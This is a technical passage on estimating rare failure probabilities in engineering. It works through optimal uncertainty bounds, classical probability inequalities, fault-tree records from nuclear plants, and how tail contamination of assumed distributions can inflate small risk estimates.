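One way to get this is to shift the surrogate. The engineer runs the full model on a fresh set of test inputs, finds the surrogate's largest over-optimistic error, and makes all the surrogate's predictions more pessimistic by that amount. A theorem limits how often the shifted surrogate can still be over-optimistic. But Bousquet calculates that the guarantee requires about 500 test runs for a failure probability of 0.1 and about 8,300 for 0.01. The same formula gives roughly 200 million for 10⁻⁶, twice as many as plain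 Monte Carlo needs for 10% accuracy, so the guarantee is not useful for very rare failures.

With fewer runs, the shift often isn't enough to make the estimate conservative. Bousquet tried the shift with small neural networks on a problem with four inputs and a true failure probability of 10⁻³. The estimates, which were meant to be conservative, averaged 6.2 × 10⁻³, but 34% of them were below the true value. He considers such results unacceptable.

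Knowledge about the response function can give a much firmer bound. If raising any input can only bring the system closer to failure, a failed run shows that all inputs at least as severe in every respect also fail, and a surviving run shows that all inputs milder in every respect survive. Each run therefore determines the outcome for a whole block of inputs. Error can come only from the inputs still in doubt, so they bound it with certainty. The gunner's problem has this property, since a thicker plate, a steeper angle and a slower ball each make perforation harder.

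In a hydraulics problem with four inputs and a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴, 200 runs gave an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The method performs worse as the number of inputs grows. With six inputs and a true value of 10⁻³, the bound after 300 runs was 1.2 × 10⁻², twelve times the true value. Bousquet concludes that the failure probabilities in published studies are still well above those of severe industrial accidents.

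### Fault trees and their record

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks the analysis of a whole power station into parts, because no single model covers everything from a stuck valve to a mistake in the control room. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what might follow each one, and use fault trees to work out how the safety systems could fail. A fault tree starts from the failure of a system and works back to failures of its components, which happen often enough for analysts to count them.

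Suppose a cooling system fails if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. Each pump fails once in 100 demands, and the power fails once in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail on a given demand is 10⁻⁴, and the probability that the cooling system fails is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. A plant that needs emergency cooling once in ten years will then be without it about once in 50,000 years. The same calculation can guide spending. A third pump would roughly halve the risk, but a fourth would barely reduce it further because power loss would already account for nearly all of it.

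Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first full assessment of this kind, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its estimate, based on an analysis of two American plants, was a core-melt probability of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The expected number of core-melt accidents at Rasmussen's rate was 0.7, but there had been at least three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted. If the rate had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%.

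The comparison is somewhat unfair because the study didn't analyse Soviet reactors or Japanese sites. American reactors had run for roughly 3,600 reactor-years by 2011 with one such accident, and the predicted rate implied about a one-in-six chance of at least one. The worldwide record suggests the predicted rate was several times too low for reactors in general, but three accidents are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

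The study did better at identifying what was dangerous. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, the kind of worst case described in the previous section. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault. The core melted because a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

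### Numerical error and the assumed distribution

Fukushima shows a different kind of error. Engineers had assessed the plant against a 5.7 m tsunami, but the one that arrived was about 14 m high. If analysts underestimate the probability of such a wave, their fault tree will understate the risk even if they evaluate the tree exactly.

Monte Carlo, importance sampling and splitting all reduce numerical error, which is the gap between the estimate and the failure probability implied by the assumed input distribution and response function. They don't correct errors in those assumptions. Renganathan and Booth take the input distribution as known. Dietrich and colleagues chose a truncated normal distribution for their quadrotor's starting conditions, and report a limit of 0.0138 with 99.9999% confidence. That confidence level accounts for the chance of an unlucky set of draws, but not for the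 possibility that the starting conditions of real flights follow a different distribution.

Likewise, simulating more shots would make the gun's 3.8% estimate more precise but give no evidence about how often thick plates appear at the range.

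## The case for bounds under weak assumptions

An engineer may know a quantity's mean but not its distribution. Worst-case analysis ignores the mean, and a probability estimate needs the whole distribution, so the engineer has to make up the rest. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel, Tim Sullivan, Michael McKerns and Michael Ortiz think engineers should use every fact they have and assume nothing more. In their method, optimal uncertainty quantification, the engineer writes down the admissible set, which contains every possibility consistent with those facts, and then computes the largest and smallest failure probabilities it allows.

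The assumed part of a distribution can affect the results a good deal. In *Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations*, McKerns, Alexander and colleagues (2019) simulated a shock in a fluid whose position depends on a small random disturbance at one wall. They compared a uniform distribution of disturbances with a truncated normal distribution that had the same range and mean. In a typical setting, the truncated normal reduced the spread of the shock's position by about a quarter. They call the choice between such distributions "somewhat arbitrary" and complain that teams with the same goals and data reach very different answers.

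### The largest and smallest failure probability

Let A be the admissible set. Each member is a pair (f, μ), where f is a response function that could be G and μ is an input distribution that could be P. The two bounds are

U(A) = the largest value of μ[f(X) ≥ a] over all (f, μ) in A

L(A) = the smallest value of μ[f(X) ≥ a] over all (f, μ) in A

If no member of A reaches the extreme value, the bound is the value that members approach. If the facts are right, the true pair (G, P) is in A, so the true failure probability lies between L(A) and U(A).

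The upper bound U(A) is optimal because, for any smaller number, some combination that fits every stated fact has a failure probability above that number. Adding a fact can only rule out combinations, so U(A) falls or stays the same.

### The seesaw

The simplest case has one uncertain quantity, Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The system fails if Y reaches a. If the engineer knows nothing else, the largest possible failure probability is 1, because Y could equal a with certainty. Suppose the engineer also knows that the mean of Y is m, which is less than a.

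Owhadi and colleagues picture the probability as a pound of modelling clay on a seesaw. The plank runs from 0 to 1 and the pivot is at m. The question is how much clay can sit at a or beyond while the plank stays level. Clay on the right should sit exactly at a, because clay further out would need more counterweight. Clay on the left should sit at 0, where it has the most leverage. If a fraction p sits at a, the plank balances when

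p × (a − m) = (1 − p) × m

which gives p = m/a. This is Markov's inequality. With a mean of 0.2 and a limit of 0.8, the failure probability is at most 25%. The bound can't be improved, since the two lumps of clay are themselves a distribution that has the right mean and fails 25% of the time.

The same argument gives a quick bound for the gun. Failure is now a hole of zero area, and the mean hole area is at least 5.5 mm². The formula gives a maximum hole area of about 9.49 mm² for any permitted shot, which occurs when the fastest ball hits a 1.72 mm plate head-on. The mean allows the most failures if every successful shot makes a hole of that size, so the failure probability is at most 1 − 5.5/9.49, or 42.0%.

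### Four classical inequalities

Mathematicians have derived bounds of this kind since the nineteenth century, and four come up often in reliability work. In the table, m is the mean of Y.

| Inequality | Facts it uses | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markov | Y is never negative; its mean | P[Y ≥ a] ≤ m/a |
| Chebyshev | The mean and the standard deviation σ | Y is kσ or more from its mean with probability at most 1/k² |
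| Hoeffding | Y is a sum of independent inputs; input i has a range of width Dᵢ; the mean | P[Y ≥ m + r] ≤ exp(−2r² / ΣDᵢ²) |
| McDiarmid | Y is any function of independent inputs; changing input i alone moves Y by at most Dᵢ; the mean | P[Y ≥ m + r] ≤ exp(−2r² / ΣDᵢ²) |

When there are many inputs, knowing that they are independent can tighten a bound considerably. Suppose a total is the sum of 100 independent inputs, each between 0 and 1, and its mean is 50. Worst-case analysis shows only that the total could reach 100. Because the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of the total is at most 5, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of a total of 70 or more is at most 1/16. Hoeffding's inequality lowers this bound to exp(−8), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Owhadi and colleagues use independence in this way to answer the pessimism of worst-case analysis.

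McDiarmid's inequality is the most flexible of the four, since it doesn't require a formula for the response. Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions*, rearrange it into a test for safety. A system meets the threshold ε if

(mean response − failure limit) / D ≥ √(ln √(1/ε))

where D² is the sum of the Dᵢ² and a low response means failure. For the gun, the limits of 8.86, 4.17 and 7.20 mm² for thickness, angle and speed give a D of 12.15 mm². At a threshold of 10% the right-hand side is 1.07, and the gun passes only if its mean hole is at least 13 mm². No permitted shot makes a hole that large, so the gun can't pass this test however well it performs. With a mean of 5.5 mm², McDiarmid's inequality allows a failure probability of up to 66.4%.

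That figure is a valid bound, but the same facts imply a tighter one. Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities generally do not give the best possible bound for the facts they use, though Markov's and Chebyshev's do. Owhadi and colleagues worked out the best bound from the facts McDiarmid's inequality uses, for up to three inputs, and for the gun it is 43.7%.

### Why a few points are enough

An engineer with a more complicated list of facts usually can't look up an inequality that matches it, and has to find the bound by searching the distributions that fit the facts. There are infinitely many, but the search is possible because the worst one can always take the form of a few lumps of probability, as it did on the seesaw.

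Suppose a distribution puts its probability on ten points and must match two averages, such as the mean and the mean square. The ten weights must satisfy three equations, one for each average and one that makes them add up to 1. Because there are more weights than equations, an engineer can raise some weights and lower others while all three equations still hold. The failure probability is the sum of the weights on the failing points, so it changes at a constant rate during such a shift, and reversing the shift reverses the change. The engineer can therefore choose a direction that doesn't lower the failure probability, shift the weights until one reaches zero, and drop that point. The engineer can repeat this until three points are left.

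With k facts of this kind, the search therefore needs to cover only distributions on at most k + 1 points. Sun and Liu (2022), in *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method*, state the general theorem, which Winkler published in 1988 and which also covers continuous distributions. Each fact must be the average of some function of the inputs, such as a mean, a mean square or the probability of a given range. A median can be included as a fact about the probability of a range. Chebyshev's inequality uses two facts, and its worst case has three points, with a small probability t standard deviations from the mean on each side and the rest at the mean.

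If the engineer knows only the ranges, k is zero and one point is enough. The largest failure probability is then 1 if any permitted input causes failure and 0 if none does, which is ordinary worst-case analysis.

Independent inputs need one more step. The engineer fixes the distributions of all but one input, applies the argument to the remaining one, and repeats this for each of the others. An average that involves all the inputs counts towards the total for each of them. The gun has one such average, the mean hole size (its lower and upper limits count as a single fact), so each input needs at most two values. The search has to find nine numbers, six values and three weights.

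The same idea helps when the engineer doesn't know the response function, because only its values at the chosen points affect the result. Two values for each of three inputs give eight combinations, so a search over every possible function becomes a search over eight numbers.

### The impact example by hand

The 37.9% bound for the gun came from a numerical search, but it is easy to reproduce once the form of the worst distribution is known. In that distribution, every shot is head-on at 2.289 km/s, and every plate is either the thickest or the thinnest permitted.

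1. For a plate 2.667 mm thick struck head-on, the ballistic limit is 2.289 km/s. At exactly that speed the ball makes no hole.
2. For a plate 1.524 mm thick, the ballistic limit is 1.045 km/s. The last factor in the formula is then (tanh 1.19)^0.4682, or 0.917, and the factor for thickness is 0.929. The hole has an area of 10.3936 × 0.929 × 0.917, or about 8.85 mm².
3. If a fraction p of the plates are thick, the mean hole is (1 − p) × 8.85 mm². It must be at least 5.5 mm².
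4. The largest possible p is therefore 1 − 5.5/8.85, or 37.9%.

The speed is a compromise because a faster ball would perforate the thick plates, while a slower one would make smaller holes in the thin plates, so the average would allow fewer failures. Pairing slow balls with thick plates and fast balls with thin ones would raise the average most, but this is impossible when speed and thickness are independent. Without independence, the bound would be 42.0%, the same figure as for the seesaw.

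The worst distribution has no tilted plates, even though tilting makes a plate harder to perforate. If every plate were tilted at 30°, the speed could rise to about 2.50 km/s and the thick plates would still stop every ball, but the holes in the thin plates would shrink to 7.64 mm². Since the gunner knows that the mean hole is 5.5 mm², the bound would be 1 − 5.5/7.64, or 28.0%. Learning that every plate is at the most difficult angle therefore lowers the largest possible failure probability, because more shots must perforate to reach the same mean when the holes are smaller.

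The hand calculation proves that a failure probability of 37.9% is possible. The claim that no higher probability is possible depends on the search, which evaluated the formula about 15,300 times. Owhadi and colleagues also allowed up to five values for each input, and the search still ended with two thicknesses, one angle and one speed. That is reassuring, but they have no theorem showing that the search always converges.

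### What each fact is worth

Owhadi and colleagues calculated how the gun's bound changes with the available facts. In the last row, the distribution is fully specified, so the result is a probability rather than a bound.

| Facts | Largest failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| Mean, independence and limits on each input's effect, by McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same facts, optimal bound | 43.7% |
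| Exact formula, ranges, independence and mean | 37.9% |
| Also a median angle of 15° | 36.5% |
| Also a median speed of 2.45 km/s instead | 30.0% |
| Also every plate at 30° instead | 28.0% |
| Every permitted combination equally likely | 3.8% |

Only the drop from 66.4% to 43.7% comes from better mathematics. Both figures use the same facts, so McDiarmid's inequality is loose here. Every later reduction, including the one to 3.8%, comes from extra facts. Owhadi and colleagues point out that someone who already knew the true distribution could easily pick a few facts that give a bound of about 4%. The difficult part for an engineer is learning those facts.

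The row for median speed also shows how a numerical search can go wrong. Suppose every ball travels at 2.45 km/s, which makes that the median, and every plate is tilted at about 26.2°. The thickest plates then just stop the ball, and the thinnest get holes of 7.92 mm². A mean hole area of 5.5 mm² allows 30.5% of the shots to fail, slightly more than the 30.0% that the search reported. The error is small, but a search that misses the worst distribution reports a bound that is too low, and an engineer could rely on that bound to certify a system.

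Sun and Liu studied how quickly the bounds tighten as an engineer learns more. They simulated a steel ball hitting a magnesium alloy plate at 200 m/s, where failure means that the back of the plate bulges too far. Five properties of the alloy were uncertain. They gave each one a distribution with two peaks but calculated the bounds using only its moments, the averages of successive powers. Knowing the mean and the mean square gave almost the same bounds as knowing the mean alone, so the standard deviation, which engineers often report with the mean, added very little in this example. Adding the average cube brought the upper and lower bounds much closer together.

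The lower bound can also be useful. In the same study, when the alloy's average yield stress was below about 205 MPa, the lower bound on the failure probability was 1, so the plate was certain to fail under every distribution that fitted the facts. More data on the other four properties could not have changed that result.

One run of Sun and Liu's full simulation took 200 seconds, so they trained a neural network on 1,500 runs to predict whether the plate would fail. Each prediction took 1.4 milliseconds. They repeated each search about 50 times from random starting points and kept the most extreme result. This makes the method practical for slow models, but the strict guarantee is lost. The network misclassified some inputs, and a search for the worst case may select those inputs. An input that the network wrongly classifies as a failure makes the upper bound too high, while missed failures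 can make it too low.

### When better knowledge of an input changes nothing

Engineers usually expect that if they reduce the uncertainty about an input, they will reduce the uncertainty about the result. With optimal bounds this isn't always so. For a system with two independent inputs, let D₁ and D₂ be the most that each can move the response, and let r be the distance from the mean response to failure. The largest failure probability is

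- 0, if D₁ + D₂ ≤ r;
- (D₁ + D₂ − r)² / (4D₁D₂), if r is between |D₁ − D₂| and D₁ + D₂;
- 1 − r / max(D₁, D₂), if r ≤ |D₁ − D₂|.

(The first condition's inequality is reversed in the introduction to Owhadi and colleagues' paper but correct in the theorem later on.) The formula for the last case doesn't include the smaller of D₁ and D₂. If D₁ is 10, D₂ is 3 and r is 5, the bound is 50%, and it stays at 50% even if the engineer removes all uncertainty about the second input.

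The gun has three inputs, but the angle does not affect its bound of 43.7%, which comes from the two-input formula with 8.86 for thickness, 7.20 for speed and 5.5 for r. In the worst case, the ball fails when thickness and speed are both unfavourable. Thickness is unfavourable 59.6% of the time and speed 73.3% of the time, so both are unfavourable 43.7% of the time. A favourable thickness adds 8.86 mm² to the hole's area and a favourable speed adds 7.20 mm², so with these probabilities the mean area is exactly 5.5 mm².

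In the worst case, the angle is unfavourable on every shot. Some input has to be favourable some of the time to produce the mean, but a favourable angle adds at most 4.17 mm², so getting part of the mean from the angle would leave fewer failures than getting it from thickness or speed. The angle would affect the worst case only if its limit were above 5.28 mm².

This calculation allows holes of up to 16 mm², far larger than any the real gun can make, because the facts limit only the changes in the hole's area. The exact formula excludes such holes, which is one reason it lowers the bound to 37.9%. Knowing only that the three effects add up, as in Hoeffding's inequality, wouldn't have lowered the bound for the gun's figures. Owhadi and colleagues show that this knowledge never improves the bound when there are two inputs, but sometimes does when there are three.

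With the exact formula, the worst distribution has a single speed and only head-on shots. Lowering the maximum angle therefore doesn't reduce the 37.9% either, but lowering the maximum thickness does. If the thickest plate were 2.36 mm, the largest failure probability would still be at least 21%. At 2.35 mm it would be zero, because the ball perforates such plates at every permitted speed and angle. A difference of 0.01 mm in one limit can thus change whether the gun passes. Optimal bounds share this weakness with worst-case analysis, and an engineer should check how much the result depends on each limit.

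Test data can be redundant in the same way. Suppose a response G depends on one input between 0 and 1 and its slope is never steeper than 1. The system fails when G is zero or less, and the mean of G is 0.5. The response can't vary by more than 1 over the range, so at most half of all uses can fail. Measuring G at the middle of the range and getting 0.5 wouldn't change this bound, because the worst response, a straight line from 0 to 1, passes through that point. Measuring 0.2 at the lower end instead would reduce the bound to 37.5%.

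Sullivan and colleagues found this in their main physical example, where only two of the 32 measurements of the response determined the bound. The true failure probability may well depend on an input that does not affect the worst case. But an engineer who needs a lower bound on the risk to certify a system can save money by not measuring such an input.

### Probability boxes

Optimal bounds require a new search for each question, but a probability box, or p-box, stores partial knowledge about a quantity in a form that engineers can reuse. It consists of two curves that bound the quantity's cumulative distribution function from above and below. This function gives the probability that the quantity is at or below each value.

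Engineers can build a p-box in several ways. If they know that a quantity is normally distributed, with a mean between 7 and 8 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, they draw the curves for the extreme combinations and take the outer edges. If they know only a mean and a range, they can apply Markov's inequality at every value.

P-boxes can combine different kinds of knowledge in one calculation. In the load-and-strength example, suppose the engineer still models the strength as normal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, but knows only that the load is between 3 and 6. If the load is always 3, the part fails when its strength is more than seven standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹². If the load is always 6, the threshold is four standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The failure probability lies between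 these two values, whatever the distribution of the load and however the load depends on the strength.

If the engineer knows only ranges for both quantities, say a strength from 7 to 13 and a load from 3 to 6, the calculation becomes interval arithmetic. The margin is between 1 (7 − 6) and 10 (13 − 3), so the part never fails. If the engineer instead knows both distributions and that the quantities are independent, the upper and lower curves of each p-box coincide, and the result is the ordinary failure probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷.

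Although convenient, a p-box can contain distributions that the original facts exclude. Take a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.2. Markov's inequality gives the highest possible probability of reaching each value, and these probabilities form one edge of the p-box. But different distributions attain different points on that edge, and a single distribution that followed the whole edge would have a mean of about 0.52 instead of 0.2. Later calculations with the p-box still give valid bounds, but the bounds may be wider than the facts justify. Analysts can reduce this excess width by recording the mean and variance alongside the p-box's two edges.

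### Are the worst distributions too artificial?

A critic can object that no real gun fires every shot at 2.289 km/s at plates of exactly two thicknesses. If no real system behaves like the worst distribution, a bound that depends on it seems as pessimistic as the worst-case analysis it was meant to improve on.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because distributions near the worst one are almost as bad. If the speeds vary between 2.20 and 2.28 km/s, the thickest plates still stop every head-on shot, and the holes in the thinnest plates average at least 8.7 mm². About 37% of the shots can then fail. Having only two thicknesses is also plausible, since a test range might stock only two gauges of plate, and this is consistent with the gunner's list of facts.

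If the engineer does have reason to rule it out, that reason belongs on the list as another fact. The most common such fact is that the distribution is unimodal, meaning that it has a single peak and falls away on either side, so it cannot have two separate lumps. The worst distributions are then made of flat blocks that start at the peak, perhaps with a spike at the peak itself, and the search is over a small number of blocks.

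Suppose the distribution of Y has its peak at 0 and falls from there. The chance of failure, meaning that Y exceeds a, is largest when some of the probability is at 0 and the rest is spread evenly from 0 to 2a (provided that 2a is no more than 1). For Y to have mean m, the evenly spread part must be a fraction m/a of the total. Half of that part lies beyond a, so the largest failure probability is m/(2a), half of Markov's bound of m/a.

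Chebyshev's inequality improves by a similar factor when the distribution is unimodal. The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, published in 1980, limits the probability of being k or more standard deviations from the mean to 4/(9k²), as long as k is above about 1.63. At three standard deviations, this lowers the bound from 11.1% to 4.9%, which is still about 18 times the 0.27% probability under a normal distribution.

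Suppose the gunner knows that all shots are head-on at 2.289 km/s. If the thickness can have any distribution, the bound is still 37.9%. If the thickness distribution must have a single peak, the worst case makes some plates exactly 2.667 mm thick and spreads the rest evenly over the range. The evenly spread plates have a mean hole area of 6.57 mm², so the bound falls to 1 − 5.5/6.57, or 16.3%. If the speed can vary again, the bound rises to at least 23%, because some faster shots raise the mean hole area and so allow more failures.

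A shape constraint is only as credible as the evidence for it. If plates come from a single manufacturing process with many small sources of variation, the distribution of their thickness may well have one peak. If they come from two suppliers, it may have two. The distribution of a part's strength may also have two peaks if an occasional batch misses its heat treatment. A small second peak can account for most failures and still be hard to see in a limited sample.

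## How much a small error in the distribution changes a small probability

Data on typical events provide little information about the tail of the distribution, as Ben-Haim objected. Two distributions can therefore fit the same measurements equally well and give very different failure probabilities.

### A mixture that looks normal

Suppose an engineer models an input as a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the input exceeds 4.75. Under this model, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁶.

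Now suppose that one value in a thousand really comes from a wider normal curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the mixture is

0.999 × 1² + 0.001 × 3² = 1.008

so its standard deviation is 1.004, an increase of 0.4%. But a value from the wider curve exceeds 4.75 about 5.7% of the time, and the failure probability becomes

0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 0.057 = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵

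This is more than fifty times the engineer's estimate. A system that seemed to comfortably meet a 10⁻⁵ threshold would miss it by a wide margin.

An ordinary sample probably wouldn't reveal the problem. With 1,000 measurements, the estimated standard deviation has a random error of about 2.2%, much larger than the 0.4% difference. The clearest warning would be a value more than 5 away from the mean, which the mixture produces about once in 10,400 draws and the pure normal curve once in 1.7 million. A sample of 1,000 from the mixture has only about a 9% chance of containing such a value, and an engineer who found one might discard it as a faulty reading.

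### Absolute and relative errors

Let p be the failure probability under the assumed distribution, and suppose that this distribution gives every event a probability within δ of the true one. The true failure probability is then at most p + δ, or

p × (1 + δ/p)

The true failure probability can be as high as p + δ, because the engineer may have put on safe inputs a probability δ that belongs on failing ones. If p is 10⁻⁶ and δ is 0.001, failure can be 1,001 times as likely as the engineer thinks. In the mixture, only 5.7% of the misplaced probability falls in the failure region, so the factor is about 57. If p is 5%, the same δ can raise it only to 5.1%, so such small errors rarely matter for common failures.

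Relative errors behave differently. Suppose the true density differs from the assumed one by at most a fraction η at every point. Adding up the density over the failing inputs gives

(1 − η)p ≤ true failure probability ≤ (1 + η)p

With an η of 10%, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ can rise to at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The mixture raises the probability so much because its relative error is very large in the tail, where its density is about 8.5 times the normal density at 4.75 and about 3,000 times at 6.

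Data mainly limit the absolute error. With 1,000 independent measurements, an engineer can be 95% confident that the observed cumulative curve is within about 0.043 of the true one everywhere. That is good accuracy for a probability of 0.5 but useless for one of 10⁻⁶.

### Flawed parts

*A Note on a Difficulty Inherent in Estimating Reliability from Stress-Strength Relationships* (Harris and Soms, 1980) describes a device whose makers seem to have been misled by an error of this kind. With normal distributions for strength and load, the calculated failure probability was 3 × 10⁻⁷, but about one device in a thousand failed in service.

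They propose that one device in a thousand had a flaw and failed under almost any load. A test of 100 devices would miss every flawed one with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. The normal model would then pass the usual tests of fit. Uncertainty about the means and standard deviations matters far less. With 100 measurements each of strength and load, the 90% upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be about 7 × 10⁻⁷, still more than a thousand times too low.

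Harris and Soms don't identify the device or show that it had such flaws, so this explanation is plausible but not established. They do explain why the central limit theorem doesn't justify using the normal model in the tail, though engineers often cite it on the grounds that strength results from many small effects. The theorem guarantees a small absolute error, but the relative error in the tail can still be large.

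Donald Neal and two colleagues at the US Army's Materials Technology Laboratory measured the effect for a part with a mean strength of 51 and a mean stress of 24, and standard deviations a tenth as large. Neal, Matthews and Vangel (1991), in *Model Sensitivity in Stress-Strength Reliability Computations*, start from normal distributions, which give slightly less than one failure per million. They then draw 1% of the strengths and 1% of the stresses from normal curves four times as wide. On a graph, the old and new curves are almost impossible to tell apart, but the number of failures rises to 1,011 per million. (They describe the factor of four as scaling the variance, but the figure of 1,011 follows only if it multiplies the standard deviation.)

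They also drew 100 values from a normal distribution and compared them with the true model and five contaminated versions of it. A standard goodness-of-fit test accepted all six models and gave the true one the lowest score. The models' predicted failure rates ranged from less than one per million to about 4,200 per million.

Guarding against contamination can require a much stronger design. If 3% of strengths and stresses come from curves three times as wide, the designer must raise the mean strength from 51 to 87 to bring the failure probability back below one in a million. If the contamination doesn't exist, most of that extra strength is unnecessary.

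Neal and colleagues agree with the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ "has an Alice in Wonderland flavor and should be banned from nonfiction literature". If an engineer has to calculate one anyway, they recommend repeating the calculation with as much contamination as the sample allows, which amounts to searching a small admissible set.

Neal and colleagues quote a more modest defence of such numbers by Alfred Freudenthal, an early advocate of structural reliability. He accepted that for complex structures they have no real significance as absolute figures, because nobody can check them, but thought they could still be used to compare designs. Such comparisons are reasonable if the same error affects every design equally, but it may not. In the earlier load-and-strength example, suppose one part in a thousand comes from a batch whose strength has a standard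 deviation of 3 instead of 1.

| Design | Failure probability, all parts normal | With one part in 1,000 from the wider curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean strength raised from 10 to 10.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Load's standard deviation cut from 0.75 to 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The ranking of the two improvements reverses, because steadier loads do little for parts so weak that an ordinary load breaks them. With the same cost of failure as before, raising the mean strength is now worth about $450,000 over 50 years instead of $35,000.

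### The pressure tube

The tenfold error that Ben-Haim calculated for a pressurised tube doesn't follow from the numbers he printed, although a corrected version of the example does produce it.

The tube bursts if the pressure p inside it is too high. In units where the mean pressure is 1, the designer assumes the density e^(−p). The true density is

[α + η(p)] e^(−p)

where η is an unknown disturbance and α is a constant that keeps the total probability at 1. In Ben-Haim's numbers, η is zero below a pressure p₁ = 4. Above it, η can be anything from zero to ν e^(−(p − 4)), with ν = 0.001. The largest such disturbance contains a probability of

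ν e^(−4) / 2 = 9.2 × 10⁻⁶

and raises the mean pressure by only 0.003%, so he is right that it would be very hard to detect.

The designer makes the wall thick enough for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ under the assumed density. Ben-Haim adds the whole 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ to this and gets 1.02 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times the intended value. But that sum is correct only if every pressure above 4 bursts the tube. He states this condition when he derives the formula, then chooses numbers that break it. Since e^(−p) is the assumed probability of exceeding p, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ means that the tube bursts at

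p = ln(10⁶) = 13.8

Nearly all of the added probability therefore belongs to pressures that the tube survives. The part above 13.8 is

0.001 × e⁴ × e^(−27.6) / 2 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴

which multiplies the failure probability by 1.00000003 instead of 10.2.

The rule for relative errors shows the mistake without integration. The true density is nowhere more than 0.1% above the assumed one, so no failure probability can rise by more than 0.1%. Ben-Haim also claims that the wall would be 20% too thin for a design value of 10⁻⁵. That claim is wrong for the same reason, because that tube bursts at 11.5.

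Starting the disturbance at 13.8 instead of 4, with the same shape, repairs the example. The disturbance then adds ν × 10⁻⁶ / 2 to the failure probability, so ν must be 18 for a tenfold increase. This means the true density at the bursting pressure must be about 19 times the assumed one, compared with at most 1.001 times in the printed example.

Even this large relative error would be hard to notice, because it involves a probability of only 9 × 10⁻⁶ and raises the mean pressure by about 0.012%. A set of 10,000 pressure readings would have a 91% chance of including none of the extra high pressures. Ben-Haim's conclusion therefore still holds, but his criterion for a good approximation fails. He suggests that the assumed density seems adequate when η is small compared with its coefficient, which is 1 here. Any disturbance that meets this criterion at every pressure is harmless, and the dangerous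 ones violate it in the tail.

### Matching the moments

Elishakoff and Santoro, in *Reliability of Structural Reliability Estimation*, call failure probabilities "extremely sensitive" to errors in the model, the numerical method and the data. Elishakoff has also studied small changes to a density that leave its moments unchanged. These changes matter because engineers often choose a distribution by matching its mean, variance and perhaps skewness to the data.

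A small change lets the normal mixture pass a check of this kind. If the main curve has a standard deviation of 0.996 instead of 1, the mixture has exactly the mean, variance and skewness of a standard normal, and its failure probability is still 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. Its kurtosis (the standardised fourth moment) is about 6% too high, but a sample of 1,000 estimates kurtosis only to within about 5%.

Two distributions can even agree in every moment. A set of lecture notes, *Method of moments*, gives a classical example. Let f₀ be the lognormal density, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is a standard normal variable, and let

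fₐ(x) = f₀(x) × [1 + a sin(2π log x)]

for any a between −1 and 1. To find the change in the r-th moment, substitute x = e^(s + r). Apart from a constant factor, the change becomes the integral of e^(−s²/2) sin(2πs) over all s, because shifting a sine wave by r whole periods leaves it the same. The values at s and −s cancel, so the integral is zero for every whole number r. Stoyanov (2014), in *Probability Distributions*, gives the general form f(x)[1 + εh(x)], where ε and h(x) both stay between −1 and 1 and the product f(x)h(x) contributes nothing to any moment.

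These perturbations change the density by at most 100% at any point, so they can at most double a failure probability. If the lognormal quantity causes failure above about 116, which it exceeds with probability 10⁻⁶, the sine wave can raise that probability only to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. At a = 1, a few hundred measurements would also reveal the change, because the density swings between zero and twice its original value in the middle of the distribution. The mixture is a much greater threat to certification, even though it matches only three moments.

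### Fitting only the tail

Statisticians who work on extreme events reply that if typical data carry little information about the tail, an engineer shouldn't use them to fit it. Extreme value theory instead fits a curve only to the values above a high cut-off u.

A limit theorem supplies the curve. For a broad class of distributions, as u rises, the amounts by which values exceed u come to follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

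P[X > u + y | X > u] ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail falls. The engineer estimates both from the values above u, then multiplies the resulting probability by the fraction of all values that exceed u. The form of the tail no longer depends on which distribution the engineer prefers.

The usual fitting methods assume that the measurements are independent draws from one distribution, which must belong to the class that the theorem covers. The formula with a positive ξ is for heavy tails, which fall off like a power of x. For lighter tails such as the normal, ξ is zero and the curve becomes an exponential. The cut-off u must be high enough for the limit to be a good approximation, and the theorem doesn't give a value for it. The theorem guarantees a small absolute error among the values above u, but the relative error can still be large far beyond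 the largest measurement.

The normal mixture shows how hard it can be to choose the cut-off. The wider curve produces only about 10% of the values above 3, so a fit to them would mostly reflect the wrong component. It produces about 74% of the values above 4, but only one value in 8,100 is that high, so an engineer who wanted fifty of them would need about 400,000 measurements.

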